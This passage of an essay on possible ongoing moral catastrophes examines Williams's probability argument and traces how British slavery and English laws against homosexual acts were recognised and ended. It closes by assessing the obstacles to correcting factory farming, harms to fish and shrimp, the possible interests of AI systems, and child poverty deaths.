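The danger is real, because 5 per cent sounds modest and few people have a feel for the difference between 5 per cent and 1 per cent. If 15 independent errors each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is only 14 per cent, and it takes 69 of them to reach 50 per cent. Merely listing possibilities can also inflate an estimate. People tend to give a higher figure for deaths from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than for deaths from "natural causes", though these are the same deaths.

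Danaher's *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* defends the reasoning with an analogy to death. Each particular cause of death may be unlikely for you, but you are quite likely to die of one of them. The analogy makes Williams's argument look slightly stronger than it is, because we already know that everybody dies. If our estimates for the separate causes added up to 10 per cent, we would know that we had missed some causes or set the figures too low. We can't check our estimates for moral mistakes this way, because the total is what we are trying to find out.

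The best outside check is probably the record of recent liberal societies, all of which committed grave wrongs. But if we use that record to set the figures, the disjunctive argument is no longer independent of the historical one. It then mainly explains why societies fail so regularly, which is still useful because we don't have to suppose that people in the past were unusually wicked or stupid.

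It is also hard to make the total probability very small. To keep it below 10 per cent with 15 independent practices, we would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each, which means expecting to be wrong about only one such practice in 140. That much confidence may be reasonable when a worry is far-fetched, but it is much harder to justify on questions that informed people have argued over for decades, such as the moral status of animals or what the rich owe the poor. A few disputed practices like these probably account for most of the total probability, and the many far-fetched possibilities add less than their number suggests.

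Finally, a practice can be wrong without being catastrophic. Someone could think it quite likely that breaking a marriage vow is wrong, yet see only a 1 per cent chance that it is as serious as harming people, as it would have to be for divorce to be a catastrophe. The 5 per cent must be the chance that a practice is gravely wrong on a vast scale, which is lower than the chance that it is wrong at all.

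Williams sometimes reaches that scale by adding up smaller wrongs. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing a hundred million pigs is as bad as killing a million people. This assumes that many lesser wrongs can add up to an enormous one, which not every moral theory allows.

The threshold matters less if a moral catastrophe is simply a large loss of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of the value of the future as many factors multiplied together, so that one very low factor can ruin the whole. Small shortfalls also accumulate. A civilisation that achieved 95 per cent of what was possible on each of 15 factors would reach 46 per cent of the best attainable value. The calculation is the same as Williams's, but here the civilisation is certain to lose more than half of what it could have had, although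 it made no single grave mistake.

### Who is content with the present?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how today's world looks from six moral perspectives. On most religious views, most people follow the wrong faith or none. Conservatives see widespread sexual impropriety, falling marriage and birth rates, gambling and drug use. Opponents of abortion regard it as killing, and there are more than a hundred times as many abortions as homicides each year. Cosmopolitans, who care about people equally wherever they live, see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases and immigration laws that keep people poor. Environmentalists see climate change and the destruction of species, and socialists see extreme inequality and alienated workers.

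Moorhouse and MacAskill mean that, on each of these groups' views, modern society has lost a significant fraction of its potential value. They don't mean that any of the groups must think the world is getting worse, or that it would be better if humanity died out. They add that the present is even worse according to many past moral views, because it lacks honour, loyalty and respect for elders.

This is good evidence that the worry does not depend on one controversial theory. A reader who rejects Williams's concern for animals may still accept the religious complaint or the socialist one. The complaints also conflict, so no policy could satisfy everyone. Some of the other groups would see the religious revival that one group hopes for as a disaster.

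It doesn't prove that the present is deeply flawed. All six views could be mistaken, and their supporters' dissatisfaction is weak evidence of deep flaws, because almost any society will disappoint people with high ideals. The views also aren't independent, since many people are religious, conservative and opposed to abortion. Several of the complaints describe a loss of value but don't show that most of society shares responsibility for a grave wrong, which Williams requires.

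The disagreement does show that many people are badly mistaken about what matters most. If abortion is as bad as its opponents believe, the majority in many countries tolerates mass killing, and if it is harmless, its opponents are trying to force women through pregnancies for no good reason. Anyone confident that their own society has avoided every serious error has to think that their side is right on every such issue and that the large numbers of thoughtful people who disagree are wrong.

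### A probability without a culprit

Williams calls his argument non-constructive because it gives a reason to believe that some practice is catastrophic without identifying which. It might be a practice that nobody has suspected. Williams offers an example that few readers will have considered: each half of the brain may have its own consciousness, with the dominant one giving orders to the other through the nerve fibres that connect them. In the worst case, America would contain 300 million slaves whose boredom and frustration nobody has tried to relieve.

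People can sometimes guard against one particular mistake. For example, someone unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them. But no policy on foreign wars is equally cautious, because a country might be fighting too many and causing needless bloodshed, or too few and abandoning people to tyrants. Precautions also compete for resources, since money spent on conservation cannot also be spent on feeding the hungry. And people cannot take precautions against mistakes they haven't thought of.

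Williams argues that a society that did as little as possible, in the hope of doing less harm, would fail in any duties it has to help others, and that its children would be as ignorant as their parents.

The argument also gives us no new reason to abandon any particular practice. On Williams's figures, each practice is still 95 per cent likely to be acceptable, so its defenders can accept everything he says and carry on as before. Defenders of all 15 practices can do this, even though at least one of the practices is probably a catastrophe.

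## How were past moral errors recognised and ended?

A society can know that some practice of its own is probably catastrophic without knowing which one to stop. Past societies did stop some of theirs. The records of two cases, slavery in the British Empire and the punishment of homosexual acts in England, are clear enough to date roughly when somebody first saw that the practice was wrong, when enough people agreed, and when it changed.

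### Slavery, from a sermon to an Act of Parliament

In a sermon from *In Ecclesiasten Homiliae*, Gregory, the fourth-century bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, discusses a verse of Ecclesiastes whose speaker boasts of having bought slaves. Gregory asks him the price in obols, a small Greek coin: "For how many obols did you value the image of God?" He argues that God gave human beings dominion over the earth, so whoever sells a person sells the whole earth too, and no buyer could afford it. He adds that a contract moths can eat does not make one person the master of another, since both breathe the same air and turn to the same dust.

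Hart (2009) writes in *The 'Whole Humanity'* that no other surviving ancient text condemns slavery as fiercely as Gregory of Nyssa's sermon. But Huffmaster (2019) points out that Gregory neither called for abolition nor clearly told his audience to free their slaves at once.

Almost 1,300 years later, in April 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, objected to the slaveholding of their English fellow Quakers. Gerret Hendricks, Francis Daniel Pastorius, and Derick and Abraham op de Graeff based the *Germantown Protest* on the Golden Rule. They wrote that Europeans at sea dreaded capture by Turkish slavers, and asked how Christians could do the same to Africans. They also argued that Quakers, who agreed that stealing was wrong, should refuse to buy stolen people. They ended by asking anyone who disagreed to explain why Christians were free to do such a thing.

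The protesters got no explanation. Friends Journal's *Here Slavery's Death Began* reports that the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the Quakers' central body in the region, considered their protest against slavery on 5 September 1688, decided that the issue was too big to address, and filed the paper away. It stayed out of sight until 1844.

For most of the century after the 1688 protest in Pennsylvania, opponents of slavery looked like cranks. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes the Quaker Benjamin Lay, who also rejected meat, tea, tobacco and capital punishment. Lay once burst into a meeting dressed as a soldier and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not ban slave-owning until 1776, according to UCLA's *First formal protest against slavery filed in Pennsylvania in 1688* (2010).

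In Britain, a national campaign against the slave trade began in 1787. Ryrie reports that its petitions gathered about 1.5 million signatures by 1791, in a country of some twelve million people. In 1792 the House of Commons voted 230 to 85 to end the trade, but the bill failed in the House of Lords. The French Revolution then made talk of human equality sound dangerous, and stories of atrocities in a slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, made abolitionists look naive. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

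Slavery itself lasted longer than the slave trade. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, explains that campaigners had expected slavery to decline steadily once traders could bring no new captives. When it didn't, they proposed a register of slaves to catch smuggling, and then kinder treatment, which Caribbean slaveholders resisted. They pushed for emancipation only after that, first gradual and then immediate. The Acton Institute recounts that William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, had written in 1807 that slavery ought to continue for a while. Parliament voted to abolish it in 1833, but made the slaves apprentices before fully freeing them.

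### Bentham's unpublished essay

Around 1785, when English courts could hang a man for sodomy, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote the first known argument in England for reforming the law on homosexual acts. In *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham, 1978), he answered the usual reasons for punishment. He argued that the act hurt neither partner, since both were willing, and gave nobody else anything to fear. Montesquieu thought that it weakened men, but Bentham pointed out that the Greeks and Romans practised it widely and had a reputation for being braver and stronger than any modern nation. Voltaire feared that it would destroy the human race if everyone did it. Bentham replied that if concern for population justified burning such men alive, then "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire", because universal celibacy would have the same effect.

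The remaining reason for punishing the acts was disgust. Bentham seems to have shared it, or at least wrote as if he did, since he calls the acts an "abomination". But he denied that disgust could justify punishment. If it could, he argued, a Protestant could not consistently condemn the Spaniards for burning Moors.

Jeremy Bentham wrote notes on sex between men in 1774 and returned to the subject as late as 1824, according to The New Republic's *Homophobia in England, 19th-century*. Schofield (2014), in *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?*, says Bentham did not dare to publish because he believed it would ruin his reputation. In the 1810s England was still executing about two men a year for sex with other men. A fragment of Bentham's essay appeared in 1931, according to the blog Jesus in Love (2016), and the full text only in 1978. By then Parliament had already legalised private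 sex between consenting men over 21 in England and Wales through the Sexual Offences Act 1967, ten years after a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising such acts.

### How long each stage took

| | Slavery in the British Empire | Homosexual acts in England |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | By about 394 (Gregory); 1688 (Germantown) | About 1785 |
| Uptake | From 1787 | 1957 |
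| Correction | 1807 (trade); 1833 (slavery) | 1967 |
| Recognition to uptake | About 1,400 years from Gregory; 99 from Germantown | About 172 years |
| Uptake to correction | 20 years (trade); 46 years (slavery) | 10 years |
| Recognition to correction | About 1,440 years from Gregory; 145 from Germantown | About 182 years |

On these dates, the longest wait in both cases was for other people to take up the argument. Neither the Germantown protest nor Bentham's full essay can have done much to shorten it. The protest was in a vault until 1844, eleven years after Parliament voted to abolish slavery, and the essay appeared eleven years after the reform it had argued for, so other people had to reach the same conclusions without them.

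The uptake dates are rough because a campaign or an official report shows that many people accept an idea, but they may have accepted it for some time. A law can also change while most people still disapprove of what it permits. The two cases are not a representative sample either. People remember them partly because someone recognised the wrong long before everyone else, which guarantees a long first interval. If a society noticed a wrong and stopped it within ten years, historians would have no forgotten early critic to rediscover. Wrongs that nobody has yet recognised are missing altogether, and their delays may be longer still.

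### Was argument the slow step?

One explanation of moral change is that it comes from argument. People discover that their own principles forbid what they are doing, and they feel pressure to stop because they want to be consistent. Huemer gives an explanation of this kind, in which reformers each see a little further than their contemporaries. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, names Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* as another example.

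The history of abolition supports this view. Ryrie thinks that even Christians who accepted slavery could find almost no religious justification for the slave trade, and that very few looked for one. Brown describes how one old defence of slavery collapsed in the eighteenth century. Lawyers had held that a captive in a just war owed his life to his captor, so slavery was a merciful substitute for death. Critics attacked this argument until it looked like a convenient fiction.

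Abolition was also expensive. The New York Review of Books cites the historian Seymour Drescher's view that Britain committed "econocide" when it gave up the slave trade in 1807. Brown adds that the movement began when the trade was at its height. Britain gave up a flourishing business after twenty years of hearing that it was wicked, and the obvious explanation is that the argument persuaded people.

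The timing of abolition is harder to explain. Gregory's argument had been available for about 1,400 years, and the Golden Rule for longer. According to 80,000 Hours, people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but a lasting movement to abolish it began only once. If good arguments were enough, we would expect several such movements. The Dutch were Protestants with the same Bible as the British, yet Ryrie says abolitionism had little influence on them, and they kept slavery until 1863.

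Bentham's 1785 essay shows that fear of other people's reactions can keep a good argument out of circulation for its author's whole life. Because nobody read the essay, the long wait that followed isn't evidence that his reasoning was unpersuasive.

Even readers who had seen Bentham's manuscripts would have had to work out which of his conclusions to trust. Schofield reports that Bentham's later writings on sex defend infanticide as well as homosexuality, on the grounds that it was better to destroy the child than the unmarried mother, whom society would otherwise drive into prostitution and an early death. Most people today think he was right about homosexuality and badly wrong about infanticide. A reader in 1814 would have found both proposals shocking, and Bentham argued for both with equal confidence.

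### Why the Golden Rule failed

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that argument among comfortable people does much less to correct moral errors than philosophers suppose. Her main evidence comes from the American debate over slavery, which she examines in *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015). White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of human beings before God. Many of slavery's defenders accepted both principles but denied that slavery violated either.

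Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves failed for much the same reason. A man who believed that Africans were naturally dependent could answer that he would want a master too if he were like that. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Anderson argues that this did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because both sides started from authoritarian, biblical and racist assumptions that fitted quite well with slavery.

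Slaveholders also defended slavery with claims about how slaves lived. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson describes endless volumes in which they claimed that slaves were happier than the "wage slaves" of the North, because an owner would not throw his workers out when the price of cotton fell. If that had been true, the Golden Rule might even have recommended slavery.

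Anderson blames moral errors on power, because people who can enforce what they want without answering to anyone find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. They bend the facts or the principle until their duties become easier, often without noticing.

This happened even to slavery's opponents. The French philosopher Condorcet believed in universal human rights and demanded equal rights for women immediately, but he wanted most slaves to wait decades for freedom. As Tam retells Anderson's account, Condorcet imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that civilisation in the colonies would break down. He also imagined that their masters, whom he knew to have committed rape and murder, could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. His principle was sound, but he misjudged how freed slaves and their masters would behave, and he lived far from anyone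 who could have corrected him.

Enslaved people could correct such errors, partly through their actions. Anderson points out that they kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking for a master, which was powerful evidence against the claim that slaves were better off than free workers. They also broke tools, walked off plantations without a pass, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs, which made it harder to believe that they accepted slavery. Tam reports that the authorities in the French Caribbean and the American South responded to such unrest by granting some rights, including free Saturday afternoons and a formal way to complain about a master's abuses. Black men who fought in wars undermined the claim that they were unfit for freedom.

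In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) studies how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried to replace slavery with free labour after abolition. She calls such attempts experiments in living, in which people test a moral principle by living under it and seeing whether everyone affected can accept the results. White observers took falling production and the freed people's refusal to work long hours as signs that they were unfit for freedom. But many freed people had switched from sugar to growing corn, potatoes and other food for themselves. White people who admired men for being their own boss might have recognised the same ambition in them. The freed people were also recovering from injuries and spending time with their families.

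Freed people fought over the terms of their work. Anderson concludes that this won them more freedom than many white abolitionists, reasoning from principle, would have given them, and that it partly corrected racist ideas about their abilities. She compares such methods to blind trials in medicine, which cannot guarantee a true result but reduce the influence of wishful thinking.

Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, likewise treats social movements as a form of moral inquiry. A movement usually has to persuade people that what the victims suffer is an injustice, that there is a reasonable remedy, and that the remedy is achievable in practice. Only the first is moral recognition in the usual sense. Campaigners who expected slavery to end once the slave trade was abolished had recognised the injustice but had not yet found a reasonable remedy.

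### Does this hold outside the United States?

One objection to Anderson is that she draws a general law from one country. The American South was unusual because its slaveholders defended slavery as a positive good and then fought a civil war over it. Her other work partly answers this objection by covering Haiti, Jamaica and Britain, but these are all cases of Atlantic slavery. Her claim that the oppressed must take part is too strong as a rule for every wrong. Many countries have laws to protect children and animals, who didn't have to organise to get them. They may have to wait longer for protection, though, because they can't refute what others say about them.

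Tam supports the point with the British case, in which the enslaved were mostly an ocean away and nearly all the abolition campaign's founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters were white Britons. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, two former slaves, campaigned and wrote influential books, but black abolitionists were a small minority. Britain's defenders of the trade avoided questions of justice and talked about national prosperity, and they seldom argued that Africans were unfit for freedom. Tam concludes that the public had known slavery was evil long before 1787, and that what changed was their idea of national honour. Being British had once been a reason to support the trade, and the campaigners made it a reason to end it.

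Tam probably understates how much enslaved people contributed to abolition. HistPhil (2023) credits the British abolition Acts of 1807 and 1833 to resistance across the Atlantic as well as to activists in Britain. Tam does grant that revolts turned some sailors and slaveholders into campaigners, and that British abolitionists relied on interviews with former slaves. Ryrie also points to Philip Quaque, an African whom the Church of England ordained in 1765 and sent back to Cape Coast as a missionary. Quaque wrote of people sold like oxen in a market and became a vital informant for the British movement.

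But taking part in the debate is not enough if the powerful set its terms. In 1742 Jacobus Capitein, a former slave born in Africa and educated in the Netherlands, published a bestselling defence of slavery. He hoped that once slaveholders felt sure of keeping their slaves, they would let missionaries preach to them. Anderson would not count this as equal participation, and she seems right.

Men who had sex with men in Bentham's England could hardly campaign for themselves. Bentham noticed that the disgrace was enough to stop them from revealing their desires even to their most trusted friends. People who dare not identify themselves to each other cannot easily sign petitions or demonstrate in the streets. This may help explain why the argument against punishing them took so much longer to gain acceptance than the argument against the slave trade, although it was, if anything, simpler.

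### Believing it and doing nothing

Brown's research raises a doubt about the table above. He argues that holding a moral view often doesn't lead people to act on it, though historians of slavery have tended to assume it does. In the 1770s American patriots blamed slavery on British merchants, and the British blamed it on American planters. Brown points out that neither side would have bothered to shift the blame if they had thought slavery was blameless. People who read about the slave trade were often horrified, but then went on with their lives. He thinks most of us treat most bad news this way, and compares it to eating meat.

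Slavery became a political issue in Britain only with the American Revolution. Brown says that everyone in the empire except the slaves benefited from slavery, so the political elite kept quiet about it until the Revolution divided them. Ryrie adds that defeat led many Britons to ask which national sin God was punishing. The loss of the American colonies also weakened the slaveholders' lobby. In 1783, the year Britain conceded American independence, a court heard an insurance claim over the slave ship *Zong*, whose crew had deliberately drowned 131 captives.

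Those who did act against slavery usually had other reasons too. Quakers withdrew from slaveholding partly to reinforce what made them Quakers. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important figure in the English movement, was 23 or 24 when it began and saw it as a way to make his name. Anthony Benezet is the only abolitionist Brown can think of to whom no other purpose mattered as much as ending slavery. Brown doesn't think the rest were insincere, only that most people need several motives before they will do anything difficult.

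It can be hard to tell whether a movement changes minds or only gives people the courage to speak. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture by Anderson, which opens with John Newton, a devout slave-ship captain who felt no scruples about his work until abolitionists began to challenge the trade. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind earlier but not said so until 1788.

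If Brown and Tam are right, most Britons already thought slavery was wrong when the campaign began. In that case, the table's date for uptake of the idea is too late, and more of the delay came between accepting the idea and changing the practice.

### Who had something to lose?

A third explanation is material conditions and institutions. Buchanan and Powell think people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when their own lives are secure, and the philosopher Hanno Sauer also attributes much of moral progress to social conditions and institutions. For British abolition, the obvious candidate is the Industrial Revolution, which happened at the same time.

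In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) tested whether industrialisation increased opposition to slavery, using about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against the slave trade and slavery between 1788 and 1833. Industrial towns might differ from others in many ways, so the study used two features that predated the factories, underground coal and fifteenth-century water mills. Places with these advantages sent more petitions as industry grew. Among the signatories of an 1806 Manchester petition whose occupations could be traced, manufacturers were the largest group, and they tended to sign early.

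Manufacturers had little to lose from abolition. Among the members of Parliament who debated it in 1833, only one manufacturer had links to colonial plantations, compared with 30 per cent of those with merchant interests, 15 per cent of the gentry and 7 per cent of those with noble titles. Manufacturers were also more likely to vote for lower compensation for slaveholders and better conditions for the apprentices.

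Financial interest does not fully explain who supported abolition. Merchants had more ties to slavery than the nobility, yet they were fairly neutral, while members with titles leaned against abolition, though not by a statistically significant margin. Manufacturers talked more than others about harm and fairness, even in debates unrelated to slavery. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that manufacturers voted for abolition because they expected to profit from it. Among prominent men, being a Quaker predicted membership of the anti-slavery society even better than being a manufacturer did.

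This helps to reconcile "econocide" with self-interest. Abolition could be costly for the nation but cost most voters and politicians very little because, as Ryrie notes, a fairly small number of people held the wealth from the trade. The arguments for abolition reached many people who would lose little money by accepting them. Industry had given some of these people more money and influence than before.

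Power also explains how abolition spread. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the strongest country in the world, and it used diplomacy and its navy to make other countries give up the slave trade, so most governments did not have to be persuaded that the trade was wrong. Brown believes that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, and that without them slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. Haiti, where the slaves freed themselves, looks like an exception.

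### What faster reasoning could have changed

If moral progress was slow mainly because arguments took a long time to develop, better reasoners would have been very valuable. Someone who could have turned Gregory's sermon into a persuasive case for abolition, with a workable plan, might have prevented centuries of slavery. Even the shorter gap between the Germantown protest and the British campaign lasted 99 years.

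On Anderson's account, good reasoners would have helped less. A good reasoner might have noticed that Condorcet treated women and slaves differently, or asked why nobody was fleeing south into slavery. But it could not have supplied the testimony of people it had never heard from, or made slaveholders listen, and experiments in living take years however quickly anyone analyses the results. Slaveholders, who had already filled volumes defending slavery without much help, could have used good reasoners too.

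If interests and power were the main obstacle, a better proof that slavery was wrong would have done little to end it. Reasoning could still have helped indirectly, by finding ways to make free labour more profitable or a compromise that the House of Lords would pass, but that is closer to engineering and politics than to moral discovery.

The 46 years between the start of the British campaign and the Act of 1833 included both persuasion and political delay. The abolitionists took five years to persuade the Commons, where they won a vote by almost three to one. The main obstacles over the next fifteen years, up to 1807, were the Lords, the fear of revolution and the need to rebuild a majority, so better moral arguments would probably have made little difference in that period.

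The last 26 years are more promising, because campaigners spent many of them learning that ending the trade would not end slavery. Denmark made a similar mistake. Its 1792 law banned the transatlantic slave trade after a ten-year transition, which Danish slaveholders used to import record numbers of slaves. Someone who thought harder about how slaveholders would respond might have foreseen both failures, even if they understood the wrongness of slavery no better than the Germantown Quakers did in 1688.

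## What stands in the way of correcting the wrongs suspected today?

Serious people already suspect that several current practices are gravely wrong, yet these practices continue. People may lack a convincing moral argument, a relevant fact, a workable alternative, or the will to act. Moral discovery supplies only arguments and facts, so speeding it up would help most where one of those is missing.

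### Farmed land animals

People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The total grew by about 1.85 per cent in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. Our World in Data estimates in *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) that 74 per cent of the farmed land animals alive at any moment are in factory farms, but warns that the global data are poor. Factory farms probably account for a higher share of the animals killed each year, because chickens are the most likely to be factory-farmed and most of them die within two months.

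A short, well-known argument against factory farming, in the philosopher James Rachels's version, is that it makes animals suffer enormously and our enjoyment of the taste of meat doesn't justify this. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, tested whether teaching this argument changes what people buy. They divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read Rachels's essay, discussed it in class for fifty minutes and could watch a short video that included factory-farm footage. The other group had a similar class about giving to charity.

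The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, without telling them. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude small snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

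Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would not detectably change what students bought. Earlier research had found that philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more than other professors do but report eating about as much meat. The experiment has weaknesses, though, because the assignment to groups was not fully random and everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. A separate test with $10 restaurant vouchers found no effect, but few students used them.

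Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian instructors. Only half the students saw the film. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students and compared them with 226 others who had not taken the classes. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among the 113 students and hardly changed among the others. The drop was larger among students who saw the film, but the sample was too small to be sure that the film caused the difference.

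It is unclear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel's team could follow students for only a few weeks or months. They also describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues, in which economics students learned about the climate and health effects of meat. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year.

The argument changes some behaviour, but people who accept it often go on eating meat. In the replication, students who agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical chose meat in 35 per cent of their larger purchases, while the other students chose it in 50 per cent. An interviewer in Current Affairs' *John Sanbonmatsu Thinks You're Lying to Yourself About Food* suggests people want "to have their ethics and their meat at the same time".

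Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), about 20 per cent of British students who watched a video on the ethics or environmental effects of meat chose a plant-based dinner, compared with none of those who watched an unrelated one. But *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a review of randomised trials, concludes that no method of reducing consumption of animal products is well validated. According to the review, people who give up red meat may also eat more chicken and fish, which is probably worse for animals. Its conclusion is provisional, because two outside evaluators were critical of the review on the whole and wanted a more systematic approach (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025).

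Some defenders of meat answer Rachels by denying that animal suffering counts for much beside human interests. Others say that an animal with a good life and a quick death has lost nothing, since it would never have existed if nobody wanted to eat it. Prindle Institute's *Why It's OK To Buy that Steak* accepts that society has a compelling case for changing its diet, but denies that this makes it wrong for an individual shopper to buy meat. Better arguments might settle whether painless killing wrongs an animal. But few people, even among those who defend eating chicken, defend the conditions in which most chickens live.

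Some improvements would be fairly cheap. A Prindle Institute article estimates that the European Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards, would reduce the birds' intense pain for about $1 more per kilogram of meat, yet the industry is changing at "a snail's pace". A dollar is a large increase for cheap chicken, and poor families would feel it most. More than 2,000 food companies have pledged to stop buying from farms that cage hens or pigs, according to Humane World for Animals' *Farmed animal welfare*, but no animals are freed until companies keep their pledges. Ending animal farming would be much harder. Williams notes that half a million American meat-processing workers would have to retrain, and farmers would have to grow different crops.

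Slow moral discovery is not the main obstacle to ending factory farming. A meat substitute that was cheaper and tastier than meat would probably spare more animals than another good argument against the practice.

### Fish, shrimp and insects

Governments record fish by weight, so estimates of how many die are rough. The wild catch was 92 million tonnes in 2024 and has been fairly steady since the late 1980s, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). Compassion in World Farming's *New study reveals shocking wild-caught fish numbers* (2024) estimates that this is probably 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year. About half become fishmeal and oil, mostly to feed farmed animals. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that fish farms killed another 130 billion in 2022, give or take about 50 billion.

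The numbers for shrimp are larger still. Faunalytics' *How Many Shrimps Are Killed For Food?* reports an estimate of 7.6 to 76 trillion killed a year, including 300 to 620 billion from farms. Farms also raise roughly a trillion insects a year, and *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* notes that investors are putting billions of dollars into expanding insect farming.

Whether all this is a catastrophe depends on which of these animals can suffer. The evidence is strongest for fish, which have nerves that respond to injury. Injured fish behave abnormally, but less so when given painkillers. Sceptics reply that fish lack a cortex, the part of the brain that human pain seems to depend on.

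The evidence that crustaceans are sentient is growing. Hermit crabs that receive small electric shocks are more likely to abandon a poor shell than a good one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell rather than just reacting by reflex. Since 2022, British law has recognised crabs, lobsters and shrimp as sentient. But researchers have studied crabs far more than farmed species of shrimp, and Rethink Priorities' *Welfare considerations for farmed shrimp* accepts that shrimp may not be sentient.

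Insects are an even harder case. Bumblebees roll small balls around for no reward, which looks like play. But insect farms mostly raise other species and kill many of them as larvae, and much less is known about larvae.

Rethink Priorities favours acting now, on the principle that uncertainty about sentience is no reason to delay preventing serious harm. Assuming that shrimp feel pain, it estimates in *The shrimp welfare landscape (1/2)* that the average farmed shrimp spends about 157 hours in severe pain, mainly because of crowding and bad water.

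So many shrimp are farmed that even a small chance they are sentient seems important. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that shrimp can suffer, and that a shrimp's suffering would matter one per cent as much as a person's. Then killing 300 billion farmed shrimp inhumanely is, on average, as serious as doing the same to 300 million people. Supporters of shrimp welfare see this as a strong reason to act. Critics think the method is flawed because it lets two guesses that nobody can check outweigh almost every human problem. The result does depend mostly on those guesses, but the assumption that shrimp count for nothing is no easier to check.

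The obstacle differs by animal. For shrimp and insects, it is mainly that we have yet to discover whether they can suffer. Farmed fish are more like chickens. Many people accept that fish can suffer, and methods of stunning them exist, yet about 70 per cent of farmed fish have no legal protection at slaughter. Wild fish also present a practical problem, since a trawler can haul up thousands at once and the crew has no easy way to kill each one quickly.

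### AI systems that might have interests

An AI system has interests only if things can go well or badly for it. Most people who take this possibility seriously think it would require experience, such as pleasure or distress, though some think having goals might be enough. There is no accepted test for either kind of interest, and nobody has shown that any existing system can suffer.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of feelings in AI systems than in animals. Unlike a hermit crab reacting to a shock, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so it could describe distress convincingly whether or not it had any. Its developers can also train it to deny having feelings, so a denial is equally uninformative.

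Researchers can examine the inside of an AI system in more detail than they can examine any living brain, but they need a theory of consciousness to know what to look for. On some theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a computer could have it. On others, it requires a living body or some other biological feature that no program can reproduce. More measurements won't settle whether an AI system is conscious while experts disagree about which measurements are evidence of consciousness.

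Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, object that attention to hypothetical machine suffering makes documented harms to people seem less urgent. They cite a tool for predicting reoffending that wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and an Amazon recruiting system that learned to mark down women. They don't claim that attention to one problem always reduces attention to the other, and the same courts and companies could deal with both. But their worry about priorities is reasonable. A company could also use discussion of its product's feelings to distract from complaints about what the product does.

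If AI systems can suffer, people may be creating and mistreating huge numbers of them. If they can't, protecting them could deprive people of useful tools and let companies avoid responsibility for what their machines do. The slow step is finding out whether AI systems can suffer. That would take philosophical progress as well as facts, because nobody knows which facts would settle the question.

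### Preventable deaths among the very poor

Nearly five million children a year die before their fifth birthday, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. That is about half as many as in 2000. According to Williams, more than a billion people are desperately poor or horribly oppressed.

Peter Singer has argued since 1972 that people in rich countries have a duty to help people in need. The charity group at Riverside read one of his later essays, in which he says that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. The essay seems to have persuaded them less than Rachels persuaded the meat group. They were slightly less willing than the meat group to say that they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think that the charity students may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would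 have to give up, since Singer's luxuries include restaurant meals. The study didn't measure donations.

Singer's critics agree that the deaths are terrible, but many deny that failing to prevent them is nearly as bad as causing them. They also object that his principle has no obvious stopping point, because after each donation there is another child to save. Others doubt that aid is the answer, because it can prop up bad governments and may do less for the poor than economic growth. Growth has contributed to the fall in child deaths since 2000, as have vaccines, mosquito nets and other aid.

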